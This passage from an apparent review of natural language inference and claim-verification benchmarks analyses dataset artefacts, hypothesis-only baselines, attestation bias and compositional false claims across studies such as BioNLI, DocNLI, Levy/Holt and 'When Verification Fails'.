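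These results are hard to reconcile with the rejection rates. On the test set, BioLinkBERT wrongly accepted about 489 negatives and wrongly rejected about 440 of the 2,000 true conclusions. Even if each error fell in a different group (a true conclusion and its false versions), only about 929 groups would contain an error. The model must therefore have classified more than 1,000 groups, over half, entirely correctly.

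The development set contains different conclusions, but a model rarely does far worse on the data used to select it. Either one of the published results is wrong or the group analysis counted correct answers differently. The finding that no group was entirely correct is therefore weak evidence that the models were inconsistent.

### Results for newer models

Later results are hard to compare with the original ones. In *What is BioNLI?*, on the dataset's website, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) ask researchers to contact them for the test set. Two later studies started from 6,308 test pairs instead of the original 9,126.

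In the first, *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained medical versions of the open-weight model LLaMA 2. Their largest model reached a macro-F1 of 0.566 on BioNLI after further training on the dataset, while their smaller model and the ordinary 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 both scored 0.447. A program that rejected every hypothesis would score 0.44 on the original test set, so the two weaker models may have learned little more than to reject hypotheses.

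In the second, much larger study, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, and most of the models were not trained on the task. They first removed pairs that they considered incomplete, irrelevant or badly formatted, which left 4,450. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 75.5% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 74.2%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, 73.4%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

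These scores look modest, especially since a program that rejected every hypothesis would be right on 78% of the original test set, though the share of negatives in the shortened set may differ. The order of the models is also odd, since GPT-4o scored 45.4% while its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 63.7%. Mistral 7B scored 3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so many of its answers were probably neither label.

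Results in other languages suggest that a model can score well on BioNLI without understanding the text. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58% on BioNLI in English but 69% in Wolof, a West African language. The model is unlikely to understand biomedical abstracts better in Wolof than in English. On MedNLI, a dataset based on patients' medical histories, it scored 82% in English and 34% in Wolof, about what guessing among three labels would give. Defaulting to the more common answer when it doesn't understand the text would explain both Wolof scores.

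An example from Yang and colleagues also shows that an outside entity can look strange. The premise is about plasminogen, a blood protein, and the hypothesis appears to replace that name with "AKT-induced", which isn't the name of a molecule. The hypothesis then includes the phrase "some AKT-induced remains in the form of an inactive AKT-induced intermediate". A model could reject this without reading the premise. The French and German translations partly repair the sentence by putting plasminogen back, so the different language versions don't pose quite the same problem.

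The example has no markers around the names. If the rest of the test set has none either, the newer models lacked the clue that made many role swaps easy for BioLinkBERT. Neither study reports separate scores for the nine kinds, so they don't show whether role swaps are harder for newer models without the markers, or whether these models still accept so many antonyms.

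## Can a model spot the false hypothesis without reading the premise?

The markers around the molecule names in BioNLI probably revealed many of its role swaps. Such clues are artefacts, traces of how an example was made that reveal its label without any inference. Artefacts arise whenever the process that produces the negatives leaves different traces in the text from the process that produces the positives. These traces can be an overused word, a typical length or an awkward phrase.

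A hypothesis-only baseline measures how well these clues predict the label. Its best strategy is to give each hypothesis the label it most often has. If every hypothesis appeared twice, once with a premise that entails it and once with a premise that doesn't, the baseline would be right exactly half the time, however strange the wording. But most builders keep the premise and change the hypothesis, so each hypothesis has only one label, and anything distinctive about the changed ones becomes a clue to that label.

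### Pairs of words

The problem is easiest to see in a simpler task, deciding whether one word is a hypernym of another, as "animal" is of "dog". The first word acts as the premise and the second as the hypothesis. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, explain how a classifier can seem to solve this task through "lexical memorization". If the positive examples in its training data include (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), it may learn that "animal" is usually a right answer and then accept any pair that ends in that word.

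Standard datasets encourage this habit. For example, the test portion of BLESS has 1,185 hypernym pairs but only 129 different hypernyms (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016, *Hypernyms under Siege*).

A switched-pair test can reveal whether a classifier judges a pair by its second word alone. The test exchanges the hypernyms of two true pairs. For example, (apple, fruit) and (dog, animal) become (apple, animal) and (dog, fruit). "Animal" and "fruit" are still typical hypernyms, so a classifier has to consider both words to see that the new pairs are false.

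Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) ran this test on their own classifier in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*. The classifier had reached an F1 of 90.7% on ordinary pairs, but it labelled up to 100% of the switched pairs as hypernyms. The rate was highest when the switched pairs used exactly the words from the hypernym pairs in its training data.

They then added 3,200 switched pairs, labelled as unrelated, to the data. The classifier now mistook only 576 of the 6,400 unrelated pairs for hypernyms. Even if all 576 were switched pairs, that is only 18% of the switched pairs. Its overall F1 fell to 84%, but the new pairs had also made the test harder.

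Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg found the same weakness in a different classifier. They added 139 switched pairs to a BLESS test, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), and the classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks true pairs above false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. A simpler method did no worse on the enlarged test than on the original. It compares the contexts in which the two words occur and needs no labelled training pairs.

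Another possible remedy is to make sure that the training and test sets have no words in common. This reduced the dataset of Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, and it doesn't fully remove the shortcut. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg found that trained classifiers still did well on words absent from the training set, possibly because those words resembled ones in it. For example, a classifier that has learned to accept "device" may also accept "appliance". Switched pairs are therefore the more direct test, because recognising a typical hypernym doesn't help a classifier reject them.

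### Sentences by people and by language models

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) drew wide attention to artefacts in sentences. A simple text classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone labelled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common of the three labels. On MNLI, the classifier scored about 53%.

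The clues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the captions. To write something true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To write something false, they used "nobody" or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged the first two habits, since their examples turned "dogs" into "animals" and added a purpose.

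Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set by whether the classifier had labelled each example correctly. The inference model ESIM, which read both texts, scored 92.6% on the examples the classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest. Its overall score of 85.8% therefore depended heavily on examples that were easy to label without the premise. ESIM still scored far above guessing on the other examples, so it wasn't just repeating the classifier's answers.

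Keeping only the harder examples doesn't solve the problem. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead.

Hypotheses written by language models are easier to label without the premise than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses using the instructions given to SNLI's workers. BERT, trained on these hypotheses alone, labelled 86–96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI's own hypotheses.

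To contradict a caption, GPT-4 most often wrote that the people were swimming in a pool. Given "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." About a third of its contradictions mention swimming, and 92% of its hypotheses with the word "swimming" are contradictions.

Each of these sentences is a good negative on its own. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. An idea becomes a clue only when it recurs thousands of times, so reviewers who read one negative at a time, as BioNLI's experts did, could easily miss it.

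The models' hypotheses also shared many patterns with those written by SNLI's workers. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses and tested it on GPT-4's, it scored 88%, well above its score on SNLI. The three models date from 2023, and the experiment used one set of instructions and no filtering, so a builder with a newer model and more varied prompts might get less repetitive text. A builder can check this with little compute by training a hypothesis-only baseline before releasing the data.

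Recent fixes focus on the training data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model labels confidently. In SNLI, these still include contradictions with "nobody" and "never". Reweighting raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about artefacts because SNLI's test set contains the same clues as its training set.

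*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to make small changes to the premise until the label changes, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. The same hypothesis then appears with different labels, so a model can no longer tell from its wording which label is right.

### Levy/Holt and the direction of inference

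A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could get many answers right without the premise, but not that a particular model did so, or how well it would do at inference if the hypotheses contained no clues. The Levy/Holt dataset illustrates this problem.

*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* divides the dataset into two subsets. In the directional subset, each pair of statements appears in both orders, and only one order is an entailment. For example, "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but not the reverse. In the symmetric subset, the positive examples are paraphrases, such as "arrived at" and "got to", and the negative examples are pairs of unrelated statements.

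The paper reports scores for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on each subset and on the two together. The scores are normalised AUC, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Training data | Score on the directional subset | Score on the symmetric subset |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | 82.9 | 9.9 |
| Symmetric | 0.2 | 79.1 |
| Both | 46.4 | 84.8 |

Similarity can't explain RoBERTa's 82.9, because the two statements are equally similar in either order. But the hypotheses alone may explain part of it, since a version trained with the word "true" in place of every premise still scored 48.9 on the same subset. The 82.9 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that RoBERTa had learned which way an inference runs.

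One likely reason is that an entailment usually runs from a specific statement to a more general one, so entailed hypotheses in the directional subset tend to have general verbs ("went to") and non-entailed ones tend to have specific verbs ("shopped in"). A model can learn that hypotheses with general verbs are usually entailed, just as a word-pair classifier can learn to accept "animal".

Word frequencies support this explanation. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared the frequencies of premise and hypothesis verbs in the Levy/Holt dataset. The hypothesis verbs were on average 2.4 times as common as the premise verbs in positive pairs, but slightly rarer in negative pairs. The researchers also found that general verbs in WordNet are about three times as common as the specific verbs beneath them.

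The clue is therefore partly a real feature of entailment, not just an accident of the dataset, so a model that uses it will often be right outside the benchmark too. But the model will go wrong whenever a common verb doesn't follow from a rare one.

RoBERTa scored 0.2 on the directional subset after training on paraphrases and unrelated statements, which it could separate by similarity alone. A model that measures only similarity would score about 0 on that subset, so the 0.2 shows that RoBERTa didn't learn direction from training that never required it. RoBERTa may still be able to learn direction from training that does.

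We can't attribute the 34 points between 48.9 and 82.9 to inference, because scores on this scale don't add up that way, as the paper warns. The full model may also use shortcuts that need both texts, such as checking which of the two verbs is more common. The paper concludes that its results can neither prove nor disprove that such models learn direction.

In another of its experiments, which is more informative, RoBERTa had to separate paraphrases, which entail each other, from pairs in which only one statement entails the other. It scored 26.9. A version that received every pair in both orders, and so had no information about which statement was the premise, scored 19.8, so information about direction helped only a little. When the one-way pairs were in the wrong order, the two scores were 45.8 and 35.6. RoBERTa was probably somewhat sensitive to direction, but much less than the score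 of 82.9 suggests.

### DocNLI's repair

A low hypothesis-only score can be just as misleading. Yin and colleagues made most of DOCNLI's negatives by altering summaries of news articles in three ways:

- **Words:** A program hid eight words, and BERT filled the gaps with its most likely guesses.
- **Names and dates:** A program replaced five of them with others of the same type from the same summary, or from the article if the summary had no other of that type.
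- **Sentences:** A text generator called CTRL wrote a replacement for one sentence.

They read 200 of the altered summaries and found none that was true of its article. But some were visibly garbled, such as one that announced a conference call "on 2025" because the program had swapped a year with a day of the month. RoBERTa, trained on the hypotheses alone, could partly tell altered summaries from real ones, which was enough to predict many labels in this first version of the dataset.

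To fix this, they added pairs in which an altered summary is entailed and pairs in which a real one is not. The table shows the four resulting kinds of pair.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Real summary | Entailed | Yes |
| Article | Altered summary | Not entailed | Yes |
| Altered summary with an extra sentence | The same altered summary | Entailed | No |
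| Altered summary | Real summary | Not entailed | Yes |

In the training set, real and altered summaries are now each entailed half the time, so recognising an alteration no longer helps a hypothesis-only model. Yin and colleagues left the third kind of pair out of the test set because its premise contains the whole hypothesis word for word, which makes it trivial, so an altered summary in the test set is still never entailed.

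After the repair, the hypothesis-only baseline had an F1 of 22.0 on the test set, compared with 19.9 for random guessing and 61.2 for a large version of RoBERTa that read both texts. Yin and colleagues describe the baseline as slightly better than random.

The test set has 33,128 positives among 267,086 pairs, which is a base rate b of 12.4%. A program that always answers "entailed" has a precision of b and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

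2b / (1 + b) = 0.248 / 1.124 = 0.221.

That is within 0.1 points of the baseline's score. A program that tosses a coin also has a precision of b, but its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is b / (b + 0.5) = 0.199, which matches the figure for random guessing. The baseline's lead over random guessing is therefore what a program would gain by accepting everything instead of half, so it is not evidence that the baseline had found a clue.

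The test set may still contain clues. The baseline was trained on the repaired training set, where altered text was as likely to be entailed as not, so its training didn't link alterations to either label. A model trained differently might reject any text that looks altered.

Suppose a program answered "entailed" for every real summary and for nothing else, without reading the premises. Each real summary appears twice among the summary pairs in the test set, once as a positive and once as a negative. The program would therefore have 50% precision and 100% recall on these pairs, which gives an F1 of 67. Always answering "entailed" would score far lower, because most of the summary pairs are negatives.

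The repair also leaves a pattern that no hypothesis-only baseline could detect. In every row of the table, the hypothesis is entailed exactly when both texts are genuine or both are altered. A model could label all the summary pairs correctly by judging whether each text looks altered, without comparing their contents. RoBERTa's F1 of 61.2 shows it didn't do this reliably, but some of its correct answers may have come from this pattern. The reliance on word overlap that HANS exposed also involves both texts, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it either.

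A small gap between a full model and a hypothesis-only baseline is also ambiguous, because the model may not have learned to use premises, or the test hypotheses may have been written to make it fail. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, reports that RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the second and third rounds after training on ANLI, and 42.6% and 41.5% without the premises. After the same training, it scored about 86% on MNLI, compared with 52–55% for the version without premises. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use premises, but workers had written the ANLI test hypotheses specifically to make it fail.

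### Hypotheses that a model already believes

A hypothesis-only baseline has to learn a dataset's clues from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model that answers from a prompt hasn't been trained on those examples, unless the benchmark was in its training text. But it may still answer without the premise, by using other information from its training to treat the hypothesis as true or false.

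In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) describe attestation bias, in which a model is more likely to answer "entailed" when the hypothesis is attested, whatever the premise. A hypothesis is attested if the model's training text appears to support it. They tested for attestation by showing the model the hypothesis alone and asking whether it was true, false or unknown.

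The main test replaced the verb phrase of each Levy/Holt premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to label the new pairs as entailment if they also labelled the hypothesis itself true. A manual check found that about 10% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so some apparent errors were correct answers. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

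McKenna and colleagues then split Levy/Holt's directional subset by whether each model's label for the hypothesis alone leads to the right answer. The models label "Google owns YouTube" as true, and "Google bought YouTube" entails it, so the label leads to the right answer. In the reverse pair, the models also label "Google bought YouTube" as true, but it doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube", so the label leads to the wrong answer. The table gives the normalised AUC on each part.

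| Model | Belief agrees with the label | Belief conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

Where belief conflicted with the label, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. The effect was less consistent on RTE, the older benchmark, where PaLM lost 3.7 points and GPT-3.5 lost 37.

Changing the names in both texts had a similar effect. If a place exports tons of something, then it exports that thing, whether the place is India or Helsinki. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names with other common names of the same type, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, while its precision rose from 62.4% to 68.8%.

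Half the pairs in this subset are positives, so these figures also give the rejection rate, which was about 44% with the original names and 75% with the new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly, from about 68% to 65%, so the large rise in its rejection rate doesn't show that it got better at inference. It had become less likely to accept a hypothesis, true or false, once the names no longer matched something it had learned.

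A model can answer without reading the premise when a benchmark makes its false hypotheses by altering true statements about the real world. If a builder changes Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris, a model can reject the altered statement from memory. It can also accept the original from memory, because the original is true. In a benchmark made entirely this way, the answer from memory always agrees with the label.

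Benchmark builders can use invented names, such as protein A, so that a model has no prior belief to rely on. They can also include true hypotheses that the premise doesn't support, so that the model has to reject something it believes. Pairing hypotheses with random premises and reversing entailments both produce examples of this kind.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried both to exploit attestation bias and to remove it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, have a model rewrite the premise into several attested alternatives, then combine its answers to the resulting questions. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, train models on counterfactual examples, in which the inference is valid but the statements needn't be true, so memorized facts don't help.

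But this kind of training can strengthen a different shortcut. Cheng, Wang and Steedman trained four open-weight models on such counterfactual examples, then tested them on Levy/Holt. They separated the pairs in which word frequency suggests the right label from those in which it suggests the wrong one. The table shows the AUC before and after training.

| Model | Frequency points to the right label | Frequency points to the wrong label |
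|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came on pairs that a model could label by preferring the more common verb. Mistral gained 18 points on those pairs and less than two on the others. The two columns may contain different shares of positives, which can affect AUC, so the gap between the columns is harder to interpret than the change within each one.

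The training data explain the result, because the hypothesis verbs were almost six times as common as the premise verbs in the positives and less than a third as common in the negatives. Counterfactual statements prevented the models from relying on remembered facts, but not from using this difference in frequency. Using verb frequency may also raise scores on BoOQA, because its negatives replace a verb with a more specific one, which is usually rarer.

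Logic puzzles test the influence of belief more cleanly, because a builder can decide separately whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies in which language models, like people, tended to accept such arguments because the conclusion sounded right, which psychologists call a content effect.

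A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, was built around the problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a dataset of 960 syllogisms (short arguments like the one about roses), balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. Always trusting the believable conclusions would therefore give 50% accuracy. The competition also lowers a system's score if believability affects its answers. With CE for the size of the content effect,

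score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

If CE is in percentage points, a CE of one point cuts the score of a system with 95% accuracy from 95 to 56. Chance alone could produce a CE of that size. With 480 believable and 480 unbelievable syllogisms, a system that is equally accurate on both would typically show a difference of about one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) likewise warns that the measure can unfairly penalise accurate systems with little bias when the test is small.

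The same paper found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, when it judged the arguments itself. The model was more useful for translating each syllogism into logical formulas, which a theorem prover then checked for validity. The prover works only from the formulas, so a believable conclusion can bias the result only if it distorts the translation.

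## Do current models fail on negatives that older benchmarks left out?

If every negative in a benchmark is false in its most prominent part, a model can reject them all by checking only that part. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu and colleagues tested whether current models do this, using negatives whose prominent part is true and whose mistake lies elsewhere. All eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of these than of the older kind, whose prominent part is false, with drops of 2 to 27 percentage points.

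### Checking one part or every part

Prominent-part checking, which Liu and colleagues call "salient-constraint checking", accepts a claim if a single piece of evidence, such as a sentence or table cell, entails c\*, the assertion that the evidence addresses most directly. Full checking accepts a claim only if every assertion is supported, though the support can come from several pieces combined. A claim is compositionally false if one piece of evidence entails c\* but the evidence contradicts some other assertion. Prominent-part checking accepts such a claim, while full checking rejects it. Finding the contradiction often requires combining several pieces of evidence.

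In the longer version of the protein premise, protein A halved the activity of protein B, and protein D cut the activity of protein E by 80%. The table shows both procedures applied to three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prominent part | Comparison | Prominent-part checking | Full checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein A halved the activity of protein B, a smaller reduction than protein D caused in protein E. | True | True | Accepts | Accepts |
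| Protein A cut the activity of protein B by 10%, a smaller reduction than protein D caused in protein E. | False | True | Rejects | Rejects |
| Protein A halved the activity of protein B, a larger reduction than protein D caused in protein E. | True | False | Accepts | Rejects |

Only the last hypothesis distinguishes between the procedures, because a reader has to compare 50% in one sentence with 80% in another to see that it is false.

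Liu and colleagues treat a lower rejection rate on such claims as a sign that a model checks only the prominent parts. But the rate would also drop if the model tried to check every part and got the harder comparisons wrong.

### Building the new negatives

The new negatives come from three existing benchmarks: NLI4CT (clinical trial reports), SCITAB (tables in scientific papers) and SciVer (charts). GPT-5-mini wrote them in four steps:

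1. Take a true claim and list five facts that the evidence states directly.
2. Write three "context" statements, each combining at least two of those facts.
3. Write three "interpretation" statements, each combining at least two context statements.
4. Change one context or interpretation statement, leave the five facts alone, and write a false claim based on the change.

The prompt rules out changed numbers and swapped labels, and requires a claim that no single sentence or table cell can refute. The resulting claims don't always meet that requirement. In one example, a breast cancer trial admits only Japanese women with HER2-positive tumours larger than 2 cm. The false claim keeps the tumour type and size, but describes women as eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The line restricting the trial to Japanese women is enough to refute this, so a model that accepts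 the claim has overlooked a condition rather than failed to combine evidence.

Another example is closer to unsupported than false. A table compares methods for directing a model's attention to an image, to boxes drawn around objects in it, or to both. GPT-5-mini changed a conclusion about one method into the claim that TVmax "consistently" achieves the highest accuracy in all three settings. TVmax comes first in the two settings where the table includes it, but the table has no result for it with boxes alone. "Not entailed" is the right label, though accepting the claim is a milder mistake than missing a contradiction.

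One member of the team checked every candidate and kept 203 of 242 for NLI4CT, 200 of 230 for SCITAB and 180 of 213 for SciVer. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous. The checker could see which statement GPT-5-mini had changed, so they could agree that a claim was false more easily than a reader who had only the evidence.

### The size of the drop

For comparison, Liu and colleagues sampled about 200 positives and 200 ordinary negatives from each benchmark. The table gives each model's rejection rate on the ordinary negatives, then on the new ones.

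| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
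| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Scores drop in all 24 comparisons. Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop on SciVer is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain any one of GPT-5.4's three drops, but together they suggest a real drop of about four points.

Mislabelled negatives could also explain the small drops. If 7% of the new NLI4CT claims were true, GPT-5.4's rejection rate would fall by the observed amount even if the model were just as good at rejecting the false ones. To explain Gemini 3.0 Flash's drop on SciVer the same way, 42% of the claims would have to be true, which is not plausible after human checking.

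The new claims are longer than the old ones, so Liu and colleagues tested whether length affects rejection rates by rewriting 50 ordinary negatives from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style. The rates barely changed, so length is unlikely to explain the difference between the old and new claims.

Larger models in the open-weight Qwen3 family did better. On SCITAB, with random variation in the output turned off, the smallest version rejected 86.5% of the ordinary negatives and 27% of the new ones. The gap shrank to 8 points for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters. But on NLI4CT, that version rejected 93.6% of the ordinary negatives and only 73.4% of the new ones.

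### Supplying the intermediate reasoning

A model could accept a compositionally false claim because it fails to find the relevant facts or because it draws the wrong conclusion from them. To distinguish between these explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models increasing amounts of the material GPT-5-mini had written before it changed anything.

When the models were given only the five facts, their rejection rates stayed about the same on NLI4CT, rose slightly on SCITAB and fell on SciVer. Adding the context statements raised the rates somewhat on all three. When the interpretation statements were added too, the models rejected nearly all the new negatives on NLI4CT and SCITAB, but their rejection rate on SciVer only returned to its original level. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them.

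The result for the five facts supports this, since models that had merely overlooked the facts should have improved when given a list of them. The near-perfect results are weaker evidence. Each false claim is based on an altered version of one context or interpretation statement, and the full set includes the original, so a model can find the conflict by comparing two sentences. The experiment also measured only the new negatives, so some of the improvement could come from models rejecting more claims overall, true or false.

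The models' written reasoning is another reason to doubt the shortcut explanation. On NLI4CT, a language model rated from 0 to 100 how thoroughly three models checked each part of a claim in their reasoning. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 80.1 on ordinary negatives and 84.9 on the new ones, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher on the new ones. If these scores are right, the models checked the new claims more thoroughly and still accepted more of them, which looks more like failed reasoning than a habit of stopping early. The scores are rough, though, because their rank correlation with a human's scores was only about 0.5.

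### Different strictness or different ability?

Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five versions of the instructions. The most lenient version told it to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted some part of it. The strictest version told it to list every part and reject the claim if any part lacked support.

Stricter instructions made the model reject more of the new negatives, but also more of the true claims. Even the strictest instructions left its rejection rate on the new negatives below its rate on ordinary ones. Plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted gave a smooth curve (an ROC curve), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its ordinary instructions fell on it. Liu and colleagues infer that model families differ in how strict they are by default, not in how well they reason.

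One curve and one extra point are weak evidence for a statement about model families. The main results allow a broader check. For each model, the table below averages the share of true claims it accepted and the share of new negatives it rejected. A model that rejected everything would score only 50%, because it would accept none of the true claims.

| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
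| GPT-5.4 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.2 | 80.8 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.0 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score within two points of each other on every benchmark, although Gemini accepts many more claims. Strictness explains nearly all of the difference between those two models. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini is much worse throughout. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on both halves of SciVer, since a stricter model would do better on the false claims and worse on the true ones. GPT-5-mini accepted 78.4% of the true claims, compared with 75.6% for Gemini, and rejected 73.4% of the new negatives, compared with 60.6%.

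GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage in rejecting the negatives because it wrote them. Liu and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 negatives from each benchmark. GPT-5-mini's rejection rate stayed at 86% on NLI4CT, fell from 82% to 74% on SCITAB and rose from 66% to 78% on SciVer. They take the lack of a consistent change as evidence against a bias.

But with 50 claims, differences of this size could be chance. More importantly, rewording a claim leaves its mistake unchanged. GPT-5-mini generated those mistakes, and it may be better at recognising the kinds of mistake it tends to generate. If so, the advantage doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's models, since o4-mini's rejection rate on SciVer fell by 24 points, almost as much as Gemini's. A better test would use equal numbers of negatives from several model families and report each model's score separately for each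 family's negatives.

Training on compositionally false claims may not fix these failures. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such claims, the model rejected claims more often in general, but its reasoning did not improve.

### What existing datasets ask of a model

Older benchmarks might still contain enough claims that require a reader to combine evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who also worked on *When Verification Fails*, looked for such claims in LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets of mostly model-written claims. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, they had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdict on 30,400 claims. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label and sorted them by type of reasoning.

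The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly supports or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much less common overall, although it occurred in about half the explanations for one set of news summaries. Step-by-step checking made up at most 0.9% of any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score mostly reflects how well a model finds and matches text. They give the example of a specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier that wrongly rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

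The method probably exaggerates how simple the datasets are. It discards the 21% of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and these likely include many of the hardest. The explanations also show how GPT-4o-mini reached its verdict, not what the claim required. A model that checked only the prominent part of a claim would write the same kind of explanation and would often reach the right verdict.

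### Constructed errors and natural ones

The mistakes language models make in ordinary use may not resemble the ones benchmark builders construct. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish natural errors, which people find in ordinary model output, from synthetic errors, which a builder inserts. "Semi-natural" errors fall between the two. The model makes them itself, but under conditions a builder has created to encourage mistakes, such as withholding a document the model needs.

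Benchmark builders still construct errors for practical reasons. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, explain that natural errors are rare, unpredictable, different for each model and expensive to label. When builders construct an error, they have a record of exactly what they changed.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), small models trained on constructed errors scored over 90% on held-out errors of the same kind. But on real errors in model-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, their accuracy was mostly between 70% and 77%. On summaries from XSum, a dataset of very short BBC summaries, it was 51–54%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper attributes the failure on XSum to a difference in the errors, since summarisers trained on XSum often invented new content.

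Training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries raised the best accuracy on XSum to 78.7%. But models trained on those natural errors reached at most 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, well below the models trained on constructed errors. Natural errors from one source can therefore be as unhelpful as constructed ones for detecting errors from another source.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They used HaluEval, in which a model was told to write the wrong answers, and two datasets of natural errors, RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+. They trained Mistral 7B on each dataset in turn, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers without training it. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model caught and its F1.

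| Dataset | Errors | Mistral 7B, trained | F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Constructed | 99.3% | 0.996 | 87.2% | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 70.0% | 0.671 | 85.6% | 0.617 |
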